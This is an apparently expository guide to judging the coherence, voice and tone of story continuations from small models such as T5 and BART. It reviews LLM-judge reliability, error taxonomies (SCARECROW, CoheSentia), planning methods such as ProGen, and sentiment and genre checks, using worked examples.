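The 73% figure may not apply to stories by T5 or BART. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke, while the losers were usually dry or confusing and only occasionally incoherent. The choice is much easier when one story has a plot and the other is incoherent, with three girls screaming for no reason. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts and disagreements with people depend on how close a pair is. General-purpose judges are therefore probably better at telling BART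 from a modern model than at telling two versions of BART apart.

A forced choice can produce a winner even when two continuations hardly differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's scores for two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 on a ten-point scale, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. When the same models had to choose between the answers, their choice often changed if the researchers repeated the question.

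Language-model judges can also favour machine-written text. Tutone and colleagues had 115 people rate 100 human stories from WritingPrompts and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People rated overall creativity about the same, at 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models'. Llama 3.3 70B, which judged the stories without being told who wrote them, gave the models' stories 5.00 and the human ones 4.90. The gap was larger for fluency, at 5.00 against 4.43. Because every machine story got full marks, the scores can't be used to choose between models.

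The study used only one judge, and each story had an average of about two human ratings, mostly from native Italian speakers who could read the stories in Italian translation, so its exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. A human continuation is still useful when a language model is the judge, but the judge's scores shouldn't be used to decide whether a model writes better than people.

Other judges have been far too harsh. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a language model rated 300 plots, half of which people considered creative. It gave only three of those 150 passing marks for both logic and originality. A 4 from one judge and prompt can mean something very different from a 4 from another, so a fixed pass mark is risky.

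Two studies from autumn 2026 report very different rates of agreement between judges and people. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a judge agreed with a human reviewer about which of two texts was better written in only 40% of 30 pairs. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (91.6%). The first judge gave an overall verdict on quality, while the second answered more specific questions, such as whether a story was complete, followed its prompt and had a certain tone, which probably explains much of the difference. Plain percentages can also look high when nearly every story gets the same answer.

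When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, the judge kept the same preference about quality in 83% of pairs. The 40% result shows that even a fairly consistent judge can often disagree with the reviewer.

The February 2026 survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* reports that language models agree well with people when ranking whole story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly when judging individual stories. Averaging over many stories cancels out some of the errors, unless they all favour the same system. A language model judge is therefore better suited to comparing two checkpoints over hundreds of openings than to choosing which continuation to publish.

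Anyone using a judge to evaluate continuations from T5 or BART should first have two people rate the same 50 to 100 continuations, then compare how often the judge agrees with them to how often they agree with each other. Narrow questions work best, such as whether the brother from the opening is still in the story. When the judge chooses between two continuations, it should see them in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order should count as a tie.

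## Recognising factual and logical incoherence

Readers who compare continuations also need names for the errors in them. A score of 2 for logic could mean that the story is inconsistent with its opening, confuses two characters or contains an arithmetic error. Readers have to check for each in a different way.

### Six kinds of incoherence

The invented sentences below could each follow the opening about the boat: *My brother sold the boat on a Tuesday. He told our mother it had sunk in the harbour.*

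| Kind | Example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the prompt | By Friday he still hadn't found a buyer. | The opening |
| Contradiction within the continuation | Mother had never learned to drive. She drove to the harbour at noon. | Every earlier sentence of the continuation |
| Confused characters | Mother admitted that she had sold it, and he forgave her. | Who did, owns and knows what |
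| Broken cause or time order | She found the buyer's receipt, so she believed the boat had sunk. | The order of events and the reasons given for them |
| Violated common sense | He carried the boat home in his coat pocket. | Everyday knowledge |
| False statement about the real world | He moved to Paris, the capital of Spain. | A reference book |

The kinds of incoherence overlap in practice. Debets gave a T5 Base model, fine-tuned on fairy tales and fantasy, an opening in which a sailor called Cap'n Bill has one ordinary leg and one wooden one. In the first sentence of the continuation, Cap'n Bill catches hold of the wooden leg of Trot, another character. This contradicts the prompt by confusing two characters. "Wooden leg" and both names come from the opening, so the sentence would raise the model's score on a measure of shared words.

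Another sample, from the T5 Base model fine-tuned only on fairy tales, has several faults in a few lines. The prompt asks for a boy's awkward invitation to a girl, told like a nature documentary. The continuation contains neither. A man named Amory glances at "the other chap", and a moment later he is looking at "her", though no woman has entered the scene. Somebody then "straightened his teeth", which violates common sense. Debets noted that the story seemed to ignore its prompt but called it coherent, though a reader who checked each pronoun would probably find it less so.

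### When a false statement is legitimate

The boat story already contains a false statement, because the brother lies about the boat sinking, and the plot depends on his lie. A reader should therefore check who makes a claim before marking it as an error. Characters can lie or be mistaken, and so can a narrator, as long as the story gives some sign of it.

*COHESENTIA* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) adopted a test for judging generated stories that the linguist Tanya Reinhart proposed in 1980. Under this test, a text is consistent if all its sentences can be true together in one world, given that world's assumptions. The world need not be ours, so a fairy tale can include a talking boat, but the boat still can't be both on the seabed and at its mooring unless the story explains how.

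Some standard examples of errors are therefore not always errors in fiction. A news report that calls Justin Trudeau the prime minister of Japan is wrong, but the same words could open an alternative history. A hundred thousand astronauts living in space would be normal in a science-fiction novel. But if a realistic story about a family in Leeds mentions them once and carries on as before, the model has most likely made a mistake.

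Reading further helps, because an invented fact usually has consequences, or at least a character reacts to it. Some oddities are explained only later, so a reader can mark them as queries and settle them at the end.

### What readers marked in 41,000 places

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed set of labels. Under its scheme, SCARECROW, readers highlight the shortest stretch of text that contains a problem, choose one of ten labels, rate the problem's severity from 1 to 3 and explain it in their own words. For repetitions and self-contradictions, they also mark the earlier passage that is repeated or contradicted. This is useful for stories because readers have to find both halves of a contradiction.

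They applied the scheme to news. The models were GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Grover (like GPT-2 XL but trained on news) and GPT-3, all decoder-only. Each model received the first sentence of an article from January 2020 and wrote a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens. Ten trained crowdworkers read each paragraph without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. In total, they marked 41,862 stretches of text in 1,308 paragraphs.

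Eight of the labels are for errors. The other two, "needs Google" and "technical jargon", are for passages that a reader can't verify or understand without help. The table shows how often readers used each error label on 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, averaged over repeated random draws. The last column covers all the texts. For each label, it shows how much of the text marked by a group of nine readers was also marked by a tenth.

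| Label | Meaning | Marks in 50 GPT-3 paragraphs | Share a single reader also marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-prompt | Unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it | 167 | 31% |
| Grammar and usage | Missing, extra or wrong words | 126 | 4% |
| Redundant | Repeats words or ideas | 115 | 35% |
| Incoherent | Confusing, but fits no other label | 97 | 15% |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts an earlier part of the text | 61 | 9% |
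| Commonsense | Violates basic understanding of the world | 39 | 2% |
| Encyclopedic | Gets a known fact wrong | 14 | 3% |
| Bad math | Gets a sum or conversion wrong | 9 | 14% |

The last column, which matters most for anyone checking stories, shows that a single reader marked only 9% of the text that the other nine had labelled as self-contradictory. Some of the missing marks reflect disagreement about the label, and some are probably false alarms by the other readers. Even so, one careful person reading a continuation once will miss a lot. Two or three readers who work separately and then combine their marks will find more.

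Under SCARECROW, Trot's wooden leg would be off-prompt, because it contradicts the opening, and the buyer's receipt would be a commonsense error. The scheme has no label for mixing up characters, and none for errors in causality or the order of events. Anyone using it for fiction should add these two labels, and drop "needs Google" unless the story depends on real events.

#### How the models differed

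Readers made an average of 4.6 marks per reading on GPT-2 Small's paragraphs, 3.8 on those of GPT-2 XL and Grover, 3.0 on GPT-3's and 2.9 on human ones. These averages include the two labels that don't indicate errors, which readers used most on human text because real news contains many checkable details.

Larger models made fewer commonsense and encyclopedic errors and wrote fewer confusing passages. GPT-3 went off-prompt almost as often as the 1.5-billion-parameter models, despite being much larger. GPT-2 Small contradicted itself less than most or all of the larger models. Dou and colleagues suggested that its text was so confusing and so far from the prompt that it rarely made a clear statement that it could later contradict. The same could easily happen with a small T5 or BART, so a low count of contradictions is a good sign only if the story contains definite facts.

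Decoding had a surprisingly large effect. When GPT-3 always chose its most probable token, it did worse than GPT-2 XL. With an added frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score by a fixed amount for each time it has already appeared, the same method did best of all the settings tested, with about as many marked errors as human text. More random sampling made GPT-3 stray from the prompt more often but repeat itself less.

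However, that apparent tie with human writers was misleading. One of the researchers reread 160 of the marked errors, half from the best GPT-3 setting and half from human articles. After weighting the results by how common each label was, the team estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were real errors, but only 9% of those on human text. Readers who expect errors will find them in good prose too, which is another reason to include human continuations in a comparison. They show how many marks the readers make when little is wrong.

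### Checking one sentence at a time

Maimon and Tsarfaty gave GPT-3 a title, asked for a coherent story and collected 500 results, which averaged 6.5 sentences. They corrected the grammar and punctuation by hand so that readers would judge only coherence.

Seven trained raters judged the stories in two ways. In the holistic version, a rater read a whole story and gave it a score. In the incremental version, the rater saw one sentence at a time, said whether it fitted what came before and, if it didn't, chose one or more reasons. The overall score came last. The reasons follow Reinhart's three conditions for a coherent text:

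- **Cohesion:** each sentence connects to earlier ones. It fails if a sentence mentions somebody who has not been introduced, or if its link to the previous sentences makes no sense.
- **Consistency:** each sentence can be true together with earlier sentences and with what the reader knows about the world.
- **Relevance:** each sentence has something to do with the title and the story so far.

One of the stories, "The Unforgiving Road", opens with three acceptable sentences about a long, dusty road. In the fourth, the sun never shone there "and the wind always blew it away". All three raters marked this sentence as not connecting sensibly with the earlier ones, presumably because it's unclear what the wind blew away. In the fifth, an unnamed "he" is angry with his friend. All three raters marked the man as unintroduced and the sentence as irrelevant to the story, and two also found no sensible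 link with what came before. The three raters gave the story 2, 2 and 3 out of 5.

The raters agreed more closely when they worked sentence by sentence. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.66 to 0.86 for the overall scores. Rating each sentence also shows where a story becomes incoherent. It takes more time, but the extra work is small for five-sentence continuations like those in ROCStories.

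Raters couldn't return to an earlier sentence and change their answer, which is a drawback for fiction. A story that begins "He had been waiting in the boathouse since dawn" introduces a man without naming him, as many good stories do on purpose. Readers of literary continuations should be allowed to withdraw a mark against such an opening once the story identifies the man.

Cohesion problems were the most common, and the number of them in a story had the strongest correlation with its overall score (−0.81, compared with −0.63 for consistency and −0.44 for relevance). So a reader's overall score may depend more on whether the sentences connect than on whether the facts agree. A continuation with well-connected sentences and a subtle contradiction could score well, which is a good reason to ask about contradictions separately. Maimon and Tsarfaty also report that one irrelevant sentence lowered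 a score more than one badly connected sentence did, and there were fewer irrelevant sentences. The weaker correlation for relevance therefore doesn't mean that readers tolerate them.

Both teams tried to automate the work. Without any training examples, GPT-3.5 did fairly well at deciding whether a single sentence was coherent, with an F1 score of 72 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found). It scored only 24 when sorting whole stories into five score groups, although that task is harder to get right by luck because it has more possible answers. Dou and colleagues trained a classifier on their readers' marks. It found many repetitions, but scored 12 for self-contradiction and found no arithmetic errors. Both tools are old, and a 2026 model would probably do much better, but it's still sensible to have an automatic judge check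 one sentence or fact at a time.

### The fifty-cent prize

In the most interesting sample in Debets's thesis, the prompt describes a farmer who is gathering pumpkins in his cornfield when he remembers some seeds he planted in the home-patch and gets out of his wagon to look. The fine-tuned T5 Base continues with a pumpkin that hardly fits into a bushel basket. The farmer sends it to the county fair, where it takes first prize. A boy asks how much the prize was. It was fifty cents, but the farmer had to pay two dollars to compete.

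The passage is fluent, stays with the farmer and his pumpkin, and doesn't loop. None of the measures in Debets's tables would find a fault in it. To notice anything odd, a reader has to do the sum:

$$\$0.50 - \$2.00 = -\$1.50$$

The farmer wins but still loses a dollar and a half. Debets considered this illogical because even the best pumpkin at the fair would not have made the farmer money.

The two-dollar fee could equally well be a joke. When a model loses track of a sum, the text normally continues with no sign of the error. Here the speaker presents the fee as the catch ("but you see the farmer had to pay two dollars") and calls the prize "some satisfaction". The farmer then fails to sell the pumpkin and takes it home for Thanksgiving dinner, so the fee is one in a series of small disappointments. A farmer could also reasonably pay two dollars for the honour of growing the best pumpkin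 in the county.

The joke probably didn't originate with T5, either. The sample closely resembles "The Pumpkin-Glory", a children's story by the American novelist William Dean Howells in *Christmas Every Day and Other Stories* (1892), which Debets used for fine-tuning. One illustration is captioned "Took the First Premium at the County Fair". In the story, a father tells his children about a farmer who plants two special seeds in the home-patch rather than risk them in the cornfield. The good little seed wants to become a Thanksgiving pie, and the bad little seed wants to be a morning-glory. The sample also has a good little pumpkin and a bad one.

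The source would also explain another apparent fault. A rater using Maimon and Tsarfaty's method would mark the boy who asks about the prize as unintroduced, because he is not in the prompt. But he makes sense as one of the children listening to the father in the source. The prompt is a single sentence from the middle of the story and doesn't mention these children.

A strange detail can therefore be an error, a joke or a passage copied from a book, and readers may not be able to tell which from the continuation alone. If T5 did reproduce Howells here, the sample is evidence of memorisation. It doesn't show that T5 can't do sums or that it can construct a joke.

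### Does predicting the next token cause the problem?

Qi and colleagues blamed incoherence on next-token training, which they believed favours local patterns over global structure, so they designed ProphetNet to predict further ahead.

The wooden leg fits this account. After "caught hold of Trot's", the words "wooden leg" are locally plausible, especially because the phrase is in the prompt. To rule them out, the model must connect the leg with its owner, who was named many words earlier.

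To test their remedy, the team trained small versions of ProphetNet that predicted one, two or three tokens at a time and compared their news summaries. Looking ahead helped a little, raising ROUGE-L from 39.06 with one token to 39.59 with two and 39.67 with three. A ProphetNet without pretraining also scored 40.66 on ROUGE-1, compared with 39.19 for an ordinary encoder-decoder of the same size.

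But these scores measure overlap with a reference summary, which is a poor test of whether the facts fit together. Suppose the reference is "The brother sold the boat and told their mother it sank", and a model swaps the characters and writes "The mother sold the boat and told their brother it sank". Both sentences contain the same eleven words, so ROUGE-1 is 100. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that both sentences share in the same order, is still 82, because nine of the eleven match.

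The outputs were also short, since the tasks were news summaries, headline-like summaries and single questions. ProphetNet's experiments support the claim that predicting further ahead improves summaries, but they didn't measure global structure and included no stories. The published ProphetNet also predicts only one token beyond the next, whereas a contradiction can involve sentences hundreds of tokens apart.

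SCARECROW gives a further reason to doubt that next-token training explains incoherence. GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 all learned by predicting the next token, yet the larger models' text was much less confusing and had fewer commonsense errors. Next-token training may slow the learning of global structure, but it doesn't prevent it. If a small T5 or BART writes incoherently, its size is at least as likely an explanation as its training objective.

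### Two remedies built on BART

HINT keeps BART's left-to-right generation and adds two training objectives, which are meant to give the decoder a representation of whole sentences and their order as well as individual tokens. The model learns to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning and to distinguish the original order of a text's sentences from a shuffled one. In the boat story, the second objective would require it to detect that selling the boat comes before lying about it. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, however, HINT scored no better than plain BART for coherence on WritingPrompts.

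ProGen changes the order in which the model writes. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Generation of Long Text with Pretrained Language Models*, suspected that writing from left to right makes it hard to plan a long text. ProGen starts with a list of important words and fills in the rest in stages, with a separately fine-tuned BART for each stage:

1. Software scores every word in the training texts with TF-IDF, which is high for a word that is frequent in one document but rare in the others. A word's importance is its average score over the documents that contain it.
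2. The highest-scoring words form a small vocabulary for the first stage. Later stages have larger vocabularies, each containing the previous one.
3. To make training data, software deletes from each story all the words outside a stage's vocabulary. What remains, in its original order, is that stage's target.
4. One BART learns to write the shortest list from the prompt. The next learns to expand it into a longer list, and the last turns the longest list into full text.

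In the four-stage version, the lists contain about 15%, 20% and 25% of the text. For the 20 tokens of the boat story, that is three, four and five words:

| Stage | Possible output |
|---|---|
| 1 | boat sunk harbour |
| 2 | brother boat sunk harbour |
| 3 | brother boat mother sunk harbour |
| 4 | My brother sold the boat on a Tuesday. He told our mother it had sunk in the harbour. |

If $x$ is the prompt, $c_1, \ldots, c_K$ are the lists and $y$ is the finished text, the probability of the whole process is

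$$p(y, c_1, \ldots, c_K \mid x) = p(c_1 \mid x)\,\left(\prod_{k=2}^{K} p(c_k \mid c_{k-1}, x)\right) p(y \mid c_K, x).$$

Each factor on the right is an ordinary left-to-right BART, but when the last BART generates its first sentence, its input already contains the important words of the ending.

A mistake in an early list can spread to everything after it. Tan and colleagues therefore replaced some random phrases in the training inputs with unrelated ones, so that each BART learned to handle imperfect lists. This helped in most of their comparisons.

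#### ProGen's own evaluation

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned each system on 1,000 texts and let it write up to 1,024 tokens. Three university students then rated 50 news articles from each system. The "Summary" system in the table uses BART to write a summary first and then the full article.

| System | Fluency (of 5) | Coherence of the whole text (of 5) | Sentences that fit what came before |
|---|---|---|---|
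| BART | 4.59 | 2.95 | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.42 | 3.41 | 74.7% |
| Summary, then text | 4.39 | 3.37 | 76.2% |
| ProGen, four stages | 4.46 | 3.83 | 86.2% |

BART was the most fluent and the least coherent. About three in ten of its sentences didn't fit, compared with one in seven for ProGen. ProGen's result is a substantial improvement, but the study was small, with three raters and 50 texts, and the raters' scores correlated only moderately (0.52).

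The students didn't rate any stories, so the only scores on WritingPrompts were automatic, and these were less favourable. One measure was the distance between generated and human stories as represented by a language model, where lower is better. ProGen scored 38.68, which was better than BART's 43.97 but worse than the 33.90 of the system that wrote a summary first. Human stories scored 28.82. On measures based on shared phrases, ProGen was barely ahead of BART. In Xie and colleagues' later test, human readers rated ProGen's stories somewhat more coherent than BART's but far less coherent than human ones.

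Planning a text's words in advance can keep it on topic, but a list of words doesn't specify who did what, so the facts can still be wrong. Tan and colleagues print a news article generated in three stages, whose first word list includes "beckham", "liverpool" and "chelsea". The finished article stays on the subject of a footballer called Ashley Beckham who joins Newcastle, but he starts no matches in a season for which he was named player of the season. The article also places the San Siro stadium in the Italian capital, though it is in Milan, and names Alex Ferguson as manager of England, a job he never held.

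The words "brother boat mother sunk harbour" fit equally well with a story in which the brother deceives his mother and one in which she deceives him.

#### What a perfect plan would achieve

Tan and colleagues also gave the final BART the important words of real articles instead of a generated list. The language-model measure fell from 39.94 for ProGen's articles to 30.16, closing about two thirds of the gap to human text, which scored 25.63. They concluded that good plans matter a great deal. Some of the improvement is unavoidable, though, since a text built around a quarter of a human article's words will resemble human articles.

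A different experiment shows what small models do with good keywords. Ghosh and Srivastava (2021), in *ePiC*, collected 2,500 short narratives, ten for each of 250 proverbs, and fine-tuned the base versions of T5 and BART to write such narratives. The input was a proverb together with the verbs and names from a narrative that a person had written for it. Crowdworkers rated the results from 1 to 5, and rated a sample of the human narratives on the same scales:

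| Criterion | T5 | BART | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness to the proverb | 2.57 | 2.75 | 3.91 |
| Interest and creativity | 3.07 | 2.97 | 3.57 |
| Fluency | 2.53 | 2.71 | 3.98 |
| Overall | 2.76 | 2.87 | 3.68 |

Both models scored about a point below people on relatedness, even though BART used 90% of the keywords and T5 used 77%. T5 and BART differed only slightly in their ratings, and T5 was slightly ahead for interest, so the ratings are a weak basis for choosing between them. There was no separate scale for coherence.

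The printed samples show how the keywords went wrong. For the proverb "Those who do not learn from history are doomed to repeat it", a person wrote about Bob, who cheats on his girlfriend and loses her, then later cheats on his wife and loses her. The keyword "broke" came from a sentence in which the girlfriend broke up with Bob, but in T5's version he "broke into town". That version also uses "A few years later" three times and ends with the woman cheating. BART's version is easier to follow, but Bob marries the woman he cheated with and never cheats again, so the story doesn't illustrate the proverb.

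For "A trouble shared is a trouble halved", T5's story starts with Mike and Josh in the third person, then switches to "me" and ends with a refusal to help. In BART's version, Josh agrees to help. Checking the names and verbs would miss most of these faults. A reader has to work out who does what to whom, and whether the ending still illustrates the proverb.

### Why longer stories are harder to keep consistent

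SCARECROW's paragraphs had at most 145 tokens, and CoheSentia's stories averaged about 150. Their error rates describe GPT-3 and older models at that length and shouldn't be applied to current models or full-length stories. Recent tests, such as the 8,800-word continuation task in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, are much more demanding.

Length matters because any sentence can contradict any earlier one. A story with $n$ sentences contains

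$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs of sentences. Suppose, purely for illustration, that sentences average 15 words and that each pair has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of containing a contradiction, independently of the others.

| Text | Sentences | Pairs | Expected contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoheSentia story | 7 | 21 | 0.002 |
| Average WritingPrompts story | 49 | 1,176 | 0.12 |
| Continuation of 8,800 words | 587 | about 172,000 | 17 |

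Real contradictions aren't independent, and most pairs of sentences are unrelated, but the growth in possible contradictions with story length still matters. A model that looks nearly perfect in short samples can produce a long story with many contradictions, so anyone who needs long stories should test at the full length.

Readers can't compare 172,000 pairs, but they can keep a list of facts and update it as they go. For the boat story, it would start like this:

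| Person or thing | Established by the opening | What would break it without an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Brother | Sold the boat and lied about it | He is surprised to hear that it was sold |
| Mother | Has been told that the boat sank | She mentions the sale before anyone could have told her |
| Boat | Sold, and not sunk as he claimed | Divers find the wreck in the harbour |
| Narrator | Knows about both the sale and the lie | The narrator wonders how it sank |

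The reader then checks each new sentence against a few lines of notes instead of the entire story. Separate entries for what each character knows are useful because, in a story about a lie, the most damaging mistake may be a single remark from somebody who shouldn't yet know the truth.

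## Recognising a lost voice or a sudden change of tone

A continuation can agree with every fact in its opening and still sound wrong. "Mother discovered the deception and was inconsolable" contradicts nothing in the boat story, but that narrator would hardly put it that way. Checking the facts won't catch this. *Lost in Stories* counted errors in long stories by many models and found almost no correlation between the number of style errors and the number of errors of any other kind.

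### A checklist for voice

It helps to write down the opening's voice before reading any continuation. For the boat story (*My brother sold the boat on a Tuesday. He told our mother it had sunk in the harbour.*), the notes might look like this:

| Feature | In the opening | A sentence that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | First person, a brother or sister | Tom's sister wondered where he had put the money. |
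| Tense | Past | Mother looks out at the harbour and frowns. |
| Vocabulary | Short, everyday words | Her countenance betrayed a nascent incredulity. |
| Register | Somebody telling a family story | The buyer shall collect the keys within seven days. |
| Attitude | Reports a lie without comment | What a wicked, unforgivable thing to do! |
| Mood | Dry, slightly comic | Blood-red clouds gathered over the cursed harbour. |

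The reader then marks each sentence in the continuation that departs from a feature of the original voice. The reader checks vocabulary and register mainly in the narration, since characters can speak in their own ways. One odd word is rarely enough to show that the voice has changed. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how language models change personal narratives, lists contractions, pronouns, punctuation and variety of words as common markers of style, but treats the pattern they form, rather than any single marker, as the evidence.

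The automatic checker in *Lost in Stories* also looks for signs such as a narrator who could read everyone's thoughts and suddenly can't, or long, complex sentences that give way to short ones for no reason. When the narrative perspective changed, the two conflicting passages were on average only 4.7% of the story apart, compared with 31% for contradictions about geography. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 420 words against 2,800, so a reader can catch most changes of perspective by comparing a sentence with the page around it.

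That method fails if the continuation has the wrong voice from the start, because the voice is then consistent throughout. A reader can detect the problem only by comparing the continuation with the story's opening.

### Lost at once, drifting or broken

A voice can fail in three ways, and they probably have different causes.

The story's voice may be missing from the first line of the continuation. If the boat story continues "Old Captain Harrow had known many storms" and stays with the captain in the third person, the model has dropped the original narrator. The most likely causes are fine-tuning data written in a different voice and a model that makes little use of its prompt.

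A story's voice may drift gradually, with no sentence differing much from the one before. For example, a narrator first mentions the insurance, then how quiet the house was, and two pages later is meditating on the sorrow of the sea. As the output grows, the decoder draws on more of its own text, so small departures can add up. Reading the last paragraph directly after the opening makes drift much easier to see.

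The narrative voice may also break abruptly. A sample in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) starts with a first-person narrator remembering the moment when everything changed. The next line is a screenplay heading for a kitchen scene, and the narrator never returns. The experiment added scores from a model of short word sequences to a language model's own scores to push it towards a chosen style. Some of the strongest settings produced nonsensical repetition. With an ordinary sampler, one unlikely token can have a similar effect, so it's worth generating the passage again before attributing the break to training.

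Good stories change tone too. Suppose the boat story continues: "We held a small funeral for the boat. The vicar, who had bought it, spoke very well." The funeral is a sudden turn, but the joke depends on the sale and the lie, and the narrator is as dry as before. A reversal in the plot can also justify a change of tone, so the comedy may reasonably stop if the mother finds the receipt. A new speaker can bring a new voice if the story makes clear who is speaking, for example by introducing a letter.

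The reader should look for a cause before the change and consequences after it. *Lost in Stories* gives an example, apparently of a style error, in which a painfully shy student stands up and tells her class that she is the most amazing person there. Her classmates are astonished, and she goes on to give an enthusiastic presentation. Their reaction shows that the change is surprising but doesn't explain it. One earlier sentence about a bet with a friend would have explained it. The checker can't reliably tell an explained change from an unexplained one, because it treats every passage as either consistent or contradictory and makes no allowance for deliberate surprises.

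### A school romance as a nature documentary

The WritingPrompts premise is a boy awkwardly asking a girl out at high school, told as a nature documentary. The events are ordinary, so nearly all the comedy has to come from the voice. A suitable story might begin: "Here, beside the lockers, the young male prepares his approach. He has been grooming for almost an hour." The narrator is an outside observer who speaks in the present tense, uses the vocabulary of animal behaviour and stays calm while the boy suffers.

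The T5 Base model that Debets fine-tuned on old books instead wrote a strained conversation in the past tense, with a "chap", people who glance "vacantly", and several repetitions of "I can't". Apart from the faults described earlier, the dialogue is fluent and keeps roughly the same early-twentieth-century manner throughout. A checker that only compared its sentences with each other might find nothing wrong with the style, but the dialogue does not match the premise in tense, vocabulary, register, attitude or mood.

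The fine-tuning data probably explains this. It consisted of ordinary passages from books, so T5 had no examples in fine-tuning of a prompt that describes a voice. A model trained this way responds to a request to narrate something like a documentary as it would to any other sentence, by continuing with dialogue.

Debets also tried FairyTailor, a story system based on GPT-2. Its continuation mentions a nature documentary as the best thing that ever happened to a young man who had an interview, then turns into a conversation about who can get girls. It would score well on a count of words shared with the premise, even though it doesn't sound like a documentary.

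### How fine-tuning data supplies a voice

The Fusion model, the two-part encoder-decoder that Fan and colleagues trained on WritingPrompts in 2018, did even worse with the documentary, repeating "the President of the United States" over and over. Its response to the sentence about the farmer gathering pumpkins is more informative. The response opened with a writer's note saying that this was the writer's first time, that criticism would be appreciated, and that the writer had tried to improve the piece and hoped people would like it. A story of sorts began only after this note, with a narrator who "had been watching some things".

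These are remarks that a Reddit user makes when posting a story, and Debets concluded that nobody had removed them from the training data. During training, a greeting to the forum is part of the correct text, just like the first line of the plot, so the model learns that stories often begin this way. The remark makes sense on the forum, but in the model's output it destroys the voice before the story has started, because there is no first-time author.

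T5 Base learned its voice in the same way, from books that were mostly more than 95 years old, and it also learned some of their formatting, including what Debets took to be marks for italics. In a later experiment, a garbled heading in capitals, "THE POLITIC RAUGHT TURKY TRUNKIN", appeared in the middle of a scene about the sailor Cap'n Bill. It looks like an imitation of a chapter title, which would be easy to learn from passages cut out of whole books.

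Author's notes, headings and markup are therefore worth deleting before fine-tuning. Searching the training stories for "first time", "feedback" and "edit:" will find many of the notes. But even with clean data, a model can't learn a voice that the data doesn't contain. A model that has to write mock documentaries needs examples of them in its training data, or at least prompts that name a voice, paired with stories written in it.

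### A mood score for every sentence

Software can help to find changes of mood in long texts. An emotion classifier reads each sentence and estimates the probability of various emotions. *All Stories Are One Story* (2025), which generated game levels from stories, combined such estimates into a single score for each part of a story:

$$V = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of emotion $i$, and $v_i$ is +1 for a positive emotion, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. The calculation ignores emotions with a probability below 0.1. If a sentence gets 0.60 for amusement, 0.20 for fear and 0.15 for surprise, and surprise counts as neutral, then $V = 0.60 - 0.20 + 0 = 0.40$.

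Suppose a program flags every change of at least 0.8 between neighbouring sentences. These invented scores show what might happen with a continuation of the boat story:

| Sentence | Score | Change | Flagged? | A reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She believed him, or at least she put the kettle on. | 0.1 | – | – | Fits |
| The aforementioned vessel was thereafter deemed a total loss. | −0.2 | 0.3 | No | Wrong register |
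| We drank our tea and nobody mentioned the harbour. | 0.0 | 0.2 | No | Fits |
| What a magical, wonderful day it was! | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | Wrong mood |
| On Friday the buyer rang and asked for the spare key. | 0.0 | 0.9 | Yes | Fits |
| Mother put down the phone and wept. | −0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | Fits, given the call |

The program flags three sentences, but only one of them is wrong. It flags the buyer's call because the mood has returned to normal, and it flags the mother's tears even though the call explains them. It also misses the legal language, which is emotionally neutral. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch that sentence but would also flag many harmless ones in a longer text.

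Any such threshold can miss slow drift. A story whose score falls from 0.0 to −0.8 in eight equal steps never changes by more than 0.1 at once. Comparing the average of the first ten sentences with that of the last ten would reveal the drift, but many good stories end in a different mood from their opening. *ViNTER* (2022), a system that writes stories about images, cites research that sorted stories from Project Gutenberg into six typical emotional curves. These scores are therefore better for choosing which passages to read than for judging them.

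Classifiers also handle irony poorly. The boat story's opening describes a lie and a sinking, so a classifier could easily score it as negative, but most readers would find it dry and a little funny.

Using sentiment to select stories can even cause a change of tone. Debets picked the best of ten stories with a program that gave higher scores for positive sentiment, reasoning that fairy tales are usually for children. After a grim opening, this program would tend to score a cheerful continuation higher than a fitting one.

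### Genre tokens and the classifier that checked them

A *genre token* is a marker at the start of the input that indicates which kind of story the model should write. During fine-tuning, every fairy tale carries one marker and every fantasy story another, so the model can learn which words and sentence patterns go with each genre. The user then chooses a marker to generate a story in that genre.

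Debets tried this with T5 Base. He added 9,856 passages from 70 books on Project Gutenberg's fantasy shelf to the fairy-tale passages and trained the model on 18,373 pairs in total. He then had the model write 300 stories in each genre and trained a small classifier to tell the genres apart. Guessing would be right half the time, since the two genres were equally common.

| Text | Placed in the correct genre |
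|---|---|
| Human passages | 74.7% |
| T5 Base with genre tokens | 81.8% |
| The same model, best of ten by the scoring program | 73.2% |
| The same model, best of ten by a human-or-machine classifier | 73.7% |

The classifier mislabelled a quarter of the human passages, whose genre was correct by definition. One reason is that the two collections resemble each other. "Said", "king", "little" and "time" are among the most common words in both, and a 500-token passage from the middle of a fantasy novel may contain no magic. A wrong label is therefore weak evidence that a single story is in the wrong genre.

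It's also doubtful whether the model's genre score of 81.8% is better than the 74.7% for human stories. The model's stories may have been more stereotyped, with clearer signs of their genre and less other content. Selecting the best of ten brought the score back to about the human level.

The experiment also does not show that the tokens determined the kind of story. The prompts seem to have come from books of the matching genre, so a prompt about a sailor with a wooden leg may have been enough by itself. A simple control would be to run every prompt twice, once with each token. If the story hardly changes, the token has little effect.

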